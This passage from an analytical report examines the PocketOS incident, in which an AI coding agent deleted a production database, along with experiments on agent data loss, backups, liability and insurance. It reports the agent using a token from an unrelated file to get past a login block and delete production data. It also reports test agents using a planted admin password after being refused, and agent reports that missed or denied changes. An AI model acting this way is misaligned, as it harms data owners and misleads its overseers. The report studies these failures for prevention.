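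News coverage distorts the cause as well as the outcome. On 14 October, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the Swedish story as disputed. A day later, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* still blamed an agent in its headline and gave TV4's finding of human error further down. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, for Vice, mentioned the human error beneath the headline but blamed the agent in the article. Prada also described an earlier case in which an agent had wiped out an entire company by deleting its code, evidently meaning PocketOS, which had by then been back in business for almost six months.

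Wang and colleagues checked their 253 incident records against the sources, which contradicted only two, including the television story. Errors of that size may be rare, but few collections of incidents are checked this way.

### Deleting data inside a database

Experiments avoid the problem of publicity because researchers count every trial, including the uneventful ones. Kaya and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this question in October 2026 and published it in November. They asked whether the damage from an agent's mistake depends mainly on the AI model, the restrictions around it or the database engine, the program that stores and retrieves the data.

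The researchers first ran a test without AI, in which a script made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or changing every row instead of one, in four widely used database engines (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite). The script then tried to recover the data with whatever the engine offered. With no preparation, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and engine ended in permanent loss. None did when the researchers had first set up the minimum backup that each engine's makers recommend.

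That result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made each backup just before the mistakes and no customer added anything in between, so every backup was fully up to date. The experiment confirms that the recommended backups work, but it can't show how much a business would lose with a backup from the night before, let alone from January.

The four engines also produced the same outcome for 20 of the 21 mistakes that the researchers could compare. The exception involved deleting a table inside a transaction, a group of commands that the user can cancel before making it final. PostgreSQL and SQLite can restore the table while the transaction is unfinished, but MySQL and MariaDB make the deletion final at once.

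In the second part, real agents worked on an invented online shop with separate production and staging data. The agents used six small AI models that anyone can download, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, all running on one laptop. In 9,468 trials across nine engines, they received ordinary requests that contained a trap. One request was to free up space on a nearly full disk. Another was to tidy the production data by removing everything the application did not use, but the list of things in use left out a backup copy of the orders.

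To measure the damage, the researchers marked every fiftieth production record. A trial counted as a permanent loss if an agent destroyed or altered marked records without a good reason and the engine's own recovery tools could not restore them. The agent's description of events did not affect the score. The following results cover the four main models, with 432 trials per engine and setting. ClickHouse's figures after recovery leave out one trial that the researchers could not reproduce.

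| Engine | Loss before recovery | Permanent loss | Permanent loss of original records | Same, with restricted permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |

Agents did about as much initial damage in each of these engines, and the differences came mostly from how much of it the researchers could undo. Cassandra makes a snapshot automatically before anyone empties or deletes a table. ClickHouse holds a deleted table for 480 seconds (eight minutes) before erasing it. The researchers ran their recovery within seconds, so an owner who noticed the deletion hours later would recover less than the table shows. MySQL might do better in practice, because its log of changes can sometimes be used to rebuild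 data, and the researchers had emptied that log before each trial.

The second and third columns of percentages differ because in 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss under the default settings, the agent destroyed only the backup copy of the orders. Often it was following the request exactly. In other trials it needed disk space, and the backup was the easiest thing to remove. A business may therefore see no damage but have no backup to restore from after a later mistake.

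Restricting the agent's permissions reduced data loss when the restriction blocked the harmful command. In Valkey, almost all losses came from commands that empty a whole database at once. When the researchers blocked those commands, the loss of original records fell from 11.1 per cent to zero. In PostgreSQL, the restricted agent could still delete individual rows, which many applications need to do, and the loss of original records did not change.

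Permanent loss under the default settings ranged from 3.0 to 16.8 per cent depending on the model. Kaya and colleagues calculated that the spread between engines was 1.13 times the spread between models, with a plausible range from 0.96 to 2.39, so they could not say whether the choice of engine or model mattered more.

Kaya and colleagues also tested whether an agent can describe the damage afterwards. In about 20 per cent of the trials with damage (149 of 739), the agent left no usable account, usually because it ran out of turns before writing one. At least 4 per cent of the reports that agents wrote missed or denied a change. An owner who restores only what the agent reports deleting may therefore overlook something, so they recommend comparing the database with an earlier state.

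Several weaknesses make the exact figures less reliable. The trials on each engine were variations on about a dozen tasks, and repeating a task usually gave the same result, so the 432 trials provide much less information than 432 independent ones would. The researchers added many of the analyses, including the split between originals and backups, after seeing the first results. No independent person checked the scoring. The team makes a database tool, though it has no commercial ties to the makers of the engines or models it tested.

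### What carries over to PocketOS

PocketOS's agent told Railway to delete the volume that held the database engine's files. It never sent a command to the engine itself. This is more like removing the disk from a computer than deleting a document on it, and Kaya and colleagues say they did not measure such deletions.

Most of the protections built into database engines would have been useless to PocketOS. Cassandra stores its automatic snapshots among its own data files, so they would have been deleted with the volume. ClickHouse keeps deleted tables for eight minutes, but the disk holding them would have been gone too. PostgreSQL's permissions can stop a user from deleting a table, but they cannot block a request sent to the hosting company. The percentages in the table therefore don't measure how likely PocketOS was to lose its data, and a different engine would not have made PocketOS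 safer on 24 April.

The experiment's finding about backups also applies to PocketOS, although the backups were deleted for different reasons. In the experiment, agents deleted a backup because it sat beside the data and looked like clutter. At Railway, the system automatically deleted the backups along with the volume. In both cases, whatever could delete the original data could also delete the backup. The recommended backup that worked well in the first part of the experiment would have saved PocketOS only if it had been stored outside the volume.

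The researchers had also left an administrator's password in one of the shop's tables. The agent saw the password in 106 of the 4,032 main trials with restricted permissions and used it in 24, nearly always after the engine had blocked something it was trying to do. PocketOS's agent likewise ran into a login problem on 24 April and then used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Its behaviour was apparently not a freak event, since much smaller models did something similar in nearly a quarter of the trials where they saw the password.

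The comparison is limited because 18 of the 24 uses occurred in a single task, where the user had asked for the change that was refused. Only two of the 24 led to a permanent loss. The models were also far weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, and the results don't show whether a stronger model would be more cautious with a stray password or more resourceful in finding one.

### Undoing an agent's changes to files

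As well as collecting complaints, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system for undoing the damage. It is a filesystem, the part of a computer's software that organises files, and it keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent still works normally and sees its own changes. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can make its changes permanent.

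The researchers tested this on 11 small projects, each containing a routine command with a hidden destructive effect. One was a program that supposedly checked code for errors but deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Anthropic's Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in 8. In the remaining 3, it accepted the changes as normal, including one in which a script copied the source files to a staging folder and deleted the originals.

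All 11 sets of original files survived because nothing became permanent without the user's approval. But the researchers did not test whether real users would spot the three remaining problems. A tired developer might approve them without checking, and the files would be lost. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an unexpected deletion easier to see than in a company's full codebase.

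YoloFS could not have reversed the deletion at PocketOS, because the request went over the internet to Railway and changed nothing on the developer's computer. But it might have stopped the agent from reading the token, because YoloFS can ask the user before an agent opens a file outside its project folder. Under the settings that the researchers tested, the agent needs no permission to open files inside the folder. Crane says only that the file containing the token was unrelated to the task, so it could have been inside or outside the folder.

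The same principle also works at a hosting company. Railway keeps a deleted volume for a 48-hour grace period, much as YoloFS keeps the original files until the user decides. Unlike YoloFS, though, Railway erases the data if nobody acts within that time.

### Guessing at the target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) measured how agents handle unclear instructions, using 2,208 versions of 69 routine maintenance tasks, some modelled on accidents such as GitLab's. Depending on the agent and model, agents acted on the wrong thing or went further than the task required in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs. The more widely quoted range of 55.8 to 67.8 per cent counts only the runs in which the agent acted. When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9 per cent of the agents' actions were safe, compared with 8.6 per cent when it was vaguest. Agents acted almost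 as often when a mistake would affect production (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent). The tests did not measure recovery, and they can't establish that a clearer instruction would have saved PocketOS's database, because Crane has not published the one he gave.

Separating test data from live data may be more dependable than clear wording. Wang and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the SaaStr accident in two versions. When the application's tests used the production database, current models wiped its records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the records survived all 15 sessions. Across their 108 replications of 96 incidents, five current models repeated the original mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, but in at most 1 per cent once the researchers removed the hazard named as the cause in the original report. The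 equivalent change at PocketOS would have been to keep any token that worked on production off the machine where the agent was doing its staging work.

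## Responsibility for the length of the outage and for its cost

The agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, but the rental businesses worked without their recent bookings for at least two days. Those responsible for the deletion were not necessarily responsible for how long the outage lasted. Cursor, for example, may share responsibility for the deletion, but it played no part in the recovery. The length of the outage depended on how recent a copy of the data PocketOS could load on its own, and on how soon Railway began the restore, which took an hour at most.

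Either company could probably have spared the businesses most of the disruption. PocketOS could have been back online on Friday evening without Railway's help if it had kept a copy of its data from Thursday night. If Railway had begun its restore on Friday afternoon, PocketOS would not have needed its own copy.

### The duty to keep a backup

Crane argues that PocketOS had backups and that Railway's product failed. Railway offers volume-level backups for data recovery and bills customers for the storage they use. Crane writes that a copy that disappears with the original is only a snapshot, and that calling it a backup is misleading. A Hacker News reader agreed, saying that accidental deletion is one of the main reasons to keep a backup and that deleting the backups should take a separate request. The founder, apparently posting there as jeremyccrane, replied that PocketOS had "trusted the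 backups of a heavily used infrastructure company".

Railway can answer that it did what its customer's software told it to do. Abdelwahab describes a rule that automated scripts have long relied on, which is that Railway runs the commands of a program that has proved its identity. The agent had a valid token for the whole account. A host also has reasons not to keep deleted data indefinitely. As another Hacker News reader pointed out, someone has to pay for the storage, and a customer may have a legal duty to erase personal data. These are good arguments against keeping permanent copies, but not against delaying deletion by a day or two, which Railway already allowed in its dashboard.

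Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), which covers large customers, also makes them responsible for their own backups and describes the service as "not intended to be the sole repository" of their data. Crane does not say whether PocketOS was on these terms. The rival host Fly.io also accepts no obligation to back up its customers' data, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which monitors companies' terms.

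Railway's practical advice is less clear than its contract. Railway's documentation page *Use Cases*, whose wording may date from after April, says that customers can turn on backups from the dashboard. A customer who did so could reasonably believe that no other backup was needed. But those backups stay at Railway, and customers can restore them only into the same project and environment, so they do not provide the second repository that the enterprise agreement calls for.

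Many engineers on Hacker News blamed PocketOS for the missing copy. One called the incident a disaster-recovery problem "at its root" and said that any business with revenue should keep a daily copy with another provider. Another wrote that a company whose newest backup was three months old was in trouble with or without an AI agent. A more sympathetic reader suspected that many critics relied on Amazon's automatic backups and had never checked what happens to them after a deletion.

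Crane has accepted part of the blame. In the reply that PC Gamer quoted, he called the production key on PocketOS's computer "our mistake". But he also holds vendors to their safety claims, and his Saturday post quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. One Hacker News reader defended relying on such claims, arguing that customers have to trust vendors at some point and cannot check for themselves how durable Amazon's storage is.

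That defence works better for Cursor's guardrails than for Railway's backups. PocketOS could not easily have tested every command an agent might try, but reading Railway's list of caveats or deleting a test volume would have shown it what happens to a volume's backups. Railway gave its product a misleading name, but PocketOS could have discovered the problem with little effort and had the most to lose by not looking.

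### The 3-2-1 rule and a nightly copy

The 3-2-1 rule counts the live database as one of its three copies. Using two kinds of storage keeps one fault from destroying them all, and the offsite copy guards against a fire or a failure at the main site.

PocketOS came close to following the rule, if its copies are counted generously. It had the live database, the backups attached to the volume, and the January copy, which was evidently stored where the deletion did not reach. The rule does not specify how old a copy may be, or whether one command may delete two of the three. What one engineer on Hacker News called a "logically decoupled" backup has to survive any command that destroys the original, and it also has to be recent enough to run the business on.

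This comparison uses invented numbers. A rental firm takes 12 bookings a day, one an hour between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and the agent deletes the database at 3 p.m. on Friday. In the first case, PocketOS has a copy at another provider, made at 2 a.m. that day. In the second, its only copy is exactly 90 days older.

PocketOS needs an hour to set up a new database and an hour to load either copy. The old copy takes three more hours because engineers have to adapt January's data to April's software. The firm then spends ten minutes rebuilding each missing booking, but only those where the car is still out or the rental has not begun. Of the bookings missing from the old copy, 900 are for rentals that have already ended.

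| | Nightly external copy | 90-day-old copy |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data at the deletion | 13 hours | 90 days and 13 hours |
| Software works again | Friday, 5 p.m. | Friday, 8 p.m. |
| Bookings missing | 7 | (90 × 12) + 7 = 1,087 |
| Missing bookings that staff still need | 7 | 1,087 − 900 = 187 |
| Staff time to rebuild them | 70 minutes | about 31 hours |

The software is down for two hours in one case and five in the other, but in both it works again before the counters open on Saturday. The main difference is the staff's workload. One employee can finish the work on Friday evening with the nightly copy, while two would need nearly all of Saturday and Sunday with the old one, and they would be serving renters at the same time.

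The nightly copy would also have made Railway's delay much less important. By the time Railway restored the data on Sunday, the firm would already have re-entered its seven missing bookings. More frequent copies would have left even fewer bookings to re-enter. One Hacker News reader said hourly backups are common because a log of recent changes is cheap to store.

The nightly copy looks better in these figures than it might in practice, because they are based on a copy that works, and GitLab's regular backups did not work in 2017. Still, adding a backup need not be a large project. In sungkhum's forum thread about the incident, another Railway customer reported adding a ready-made backup template after reading Crane's post.

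### The wait for Railway

PocketOS had no recent copy of its data, so it depended on Railway's support. Cooper has admitted that the support ticket lapsed for more than 24 hours. Crane announced the recovery between 6 p.m. and midnight on Sunday, so without the lapse the recovery might have come by Saturday night. That would have been too late for renters who arrived on Saturday morning but in time for those who arrived on Sunday, so the lapse explains the second day of disruption better than the first.

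Railway may not have owed PocketOS a faster answer. According to Railway's *Support*, as it stood in December 2026, customers on the Pro plan usually get help within 72 hours, with no guaranteed response time. Crane's announcement came 48 to 60 hours after the deletion. Crane does not say which plan PocketOS had, but if it was on the Pro plan under similar terms, it had its data back within the usual 72 hours for a reply.

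Railway offers faster support through its Business Class, for which customers become eligible once they spend $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year. It promises these customers that it will acknowledge a production outage within an hour, at any time of day, and a problem with a feature such as volumes on the same business day. Its definition of a production outage covers platform failures and overloaded systems but does not mention deletions by a customer, so PocketOS's request might have fallen into the slower category. Even then, Railway would have had to acknowledge it by 9 p.m. Pacific time on Friday.

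Crane's demand that hosts publish recovery times is reasonable, because acknowledging a problem does not restore the data. None of the support plans on Railway's page includes a promised time for restoring data, although enterprise customers can negotiate their own service commitments. Even a published recovery time of three days would have helped PocketOS, because the company could have seen beforehand that it needed its own copy of the data.

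### What a legal claim would have faced

Crane wrote on Saturday that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel. Railway's enterprise agreement would have made a claim against the company difficult. It excludes liability for lost revenue and for the "loss, interruption, delay or recovery of any data", even if Railway could have foreseen the harm. It limits total liability for other damages to what the customer paid in the preceding 12 months.

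The agreement also provides credits when Railway's service is available for less than 99.5 per cent of a month. April has 720 hours, so with an outage of 48 to 60 hours the service would have been available for about 92 to 93 per cent of the month. Below 95 per cent, the credit is the whole monthly fee, or $500 in this example. But Railway owes the credit only if a defect in its service caused the outage, and it would probably reply that the service had worked as designed.

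Customers not covered by the enterprise agreement have different terms. The summary in Railway's *Terms of Service* lists unspecified caps on damages, arbitration and a waiver of class actions. It also lists the customer's responsibility for keeping its credentials secure, which would have been an obvious defence for Railway.

The limits in the enterprise agreement do not apply to gross negligence. Under California law, which governs the agreement, that means roughly an extreme departure from ordinary care. PocketOS's best evidence would have been the case of antjanlaban, who lost a production database through the same command 11 days earlier. Railway's staff knew then that the API lacked the dashboard's grace period. But Railway had documented that the command was permanent, and it did recover PocketOS's data. A forgotten support ticket sounds more like ordinary carelessness. A court could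 see it differently, but suing over one weekend's losses would have been a considerable risk for PocketOS.

Early legal commentary did not settle how to divide the liability. In *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, Priebe (2026), of the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, blamed governance failures at both companies but wrongly described the deletion command as unauthenticated. Almost all of the fault would have been Railway's if it had accepted a command without credentials. But the agent used PocketOS's valid token, and the enterprise agreement makes customers liable for what happens through their access.

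To assess a claim against Cursor, a lawyer would have needed to know what Cursor had actually promised and how far it had limited its liability. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation and marketing, but not a contract.

### The cost to the rental businesses

The rental businesses bore much of the cost, though they had the least direct connection to the companies that could have prevented it. They presumably had contracts with PocketOS but not with Railway or Cursor. What PocketOS owed them would depend on the terms of those contracts, which Crane's post does not describe.

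For example, the outage costs the invented firm from the earlier comparison about $1,580. Its staff spend about 31 hours rebuilding bookings, which costs about $780 at $25 an hour. It also loses one four-day rental at $200 a day because it promised the same car to two people. If the firm pays PocketOS $300 a month, a refund for the three days from Friday to Sunday would be $30.

If 40 such firms claimed their full losses, PocketOS would owe them $63,200. It could recover at most $6,000 from Railway under the assumed fees, and perhaps nothing, since the agreement excludes lost revenue and data. PocketOS would have to pay the difference, or the rental firms would bear it if their contracts with PocketOS limited its liability. The full restore returned the firms' records but did not compensate them for the hours they had spent replacing those records.

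If a rental business had sued Railway directly, PocketOS might still have had to pay. Under the enterprise agreement, a customer must cover Railway's losses from outside claims that result from the customer's negligence. If a court had traced the business's loss to the exposed token, Railway could have tried to recover its own losses from PocketOS.

PocketOS would probably not have escaped a claim by blaming the agent. The insurance paper *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* discusses a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and awarded the customer 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind American courts, and it concerned false information, not deleted records. But a rental business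 could similarly argue that PocketOS chose the tool and gave it access.

### Whether insurance would have paid

The same paper uses PocketOS to illustrate a method for judging whether a company could pass an AI-related loss on to an insurer. The method gives three scores, each from 0 to 3. The control boundary score (C) measures whether technical limits kept the AI system within its permitted role. The evidence score (E) measures how well surviving records can show what happened. The insurance response score (R) measures whether insurance covers the resulting loss.

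| Part | PocketOS's score | Meaning of the score | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (C) | 0 | no enforceable limit on the agent | production credentials and backups out of the agent's reach, or independent approval |
| Evidence (E) | 2 | retained records that can be matched across systems | prompts, commands, access logs and loss calculations kept together |
| Insurance (R) | 1 | existing policies might respond, but uncertainly | wording that clearly covers the loss, and proof that PocketOS met the policy's conditions |

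A loss is ready to transfer to an insurer only if all three scores are at least 2. A control score of 0 makes the case "unbounded", whatever the other scores are. PocketOS scores 0 on control because it told the agent not to run destructive commands, but nothing technical prevented the agent from running them.

The paper separates PocketOS's own loss of data and revenue from claims by its customers, the rental businesses. Cyber insurance, data-restoration cover or business-interruption cover might pay for PocketOS's own loss. Errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's professional services, would more naturally cover the customers' claims. Those claims would depend partly on the level of service PocketOS had promised.

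PocketOS's backups could also have weakened an insurance claim. According to the paper, cyber and restoration policies commonly require the insured company to isolate its backups, and copies that disappear with the original do not meet that requirement. PocketOS might have cited Railway's offsite disaster backups, but it had not arranged them and could not restore them itself. A nightly copy at another provider would have shortened the outage and strengthened a claim.

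An insurer that paid a claim could try to recover the money from Railway or Cursor, a process called subrogation. The paper warns that liability caps in a vendor's contract weaken such attempts. Under the enterprise agreement, an insurer standing in PocketOS's place would generally face the same exclusions and limit as PocketOS.

Two of the scores look generous. The insurance score is supposed to reflect a policy that the company holds, and the method calls for the lower score when evidence for the higher one is missing. The paper found no public sign that PocketOS had relevant cover, so a 0 would be easier to defend than a 1. The paper labels the score a reading of the insurance market, so it indicates only that suitable policies might exist. The evidence score relies on public reports, which do not show when PocketOS completed its interim restore or which copy Railway used for the full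 one. PocketOS may have better private records.

The scores also don't measure the size of a loss. The SaaStr database deletion gets the same three scores as PocketOS, although Lemkin apparently had his data back within half a day. The method has not been tested on a large set of insurance claims, and its cases are meant as illustrations. It is more useful as a checklist of what an insurer might ask than as an estimate of what PocketOS could have recovered.

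### PocketOS after the restore

Crane became much friendlier towards Railway once the data was safe. On Saturday he had urged Railway's customers to reconsider using it. In the recovery announcement that Tom's Hardware reproduces, he proposed working together on Railway's tools and wrote that he had "always LOVED the service stack and tooling". The restore also removed the largest part of any claim, which left mainly the costs of the weekend.

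On the Tuesday after the outage, he told Leib that he was still "extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day. He added that people did not fully understand the risks, "because I thought we were protected".

The fullest later account comes from ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling AI agents. *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?* announces two video interviews with Crane, one recorded while he was at the company's conference in Las Vegas. In *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, the interviewer describes Crane sharing his screen to show the agent's rules, the file with the token, the session log and the deletion event in his Railway dashboard. PocketOS therefore still had access to its Railway account, though the article does not establish that its production database was still there.

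Leib's report and ServiceNow's article do not mention a lawsuit, a settlement, refunds or departing customers, but this is only weak evidence that there were none. Leib wrote three days after the restore, when a business might not yet have decided whether to leave, and ServiceNow interviewed its guest about AI agents rather than his company's finances.

ServiceNow's interviewer also asked Crane what was different now. The interviewer reports that "Crane showed me his answer" but does not describe it. The article argues that PocketOS lacked a single system to oversee its agent, which is what ServiceNow sells. It never mentions that Railway recovered the data, and none of its five lessons recommends keeping a copy with another provider. Better control of agents might prevent another deletion, but it would do little to shorten the outage if one happened. The article does not say whether PocketOS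 now has a recent copy of its data outside Railway.
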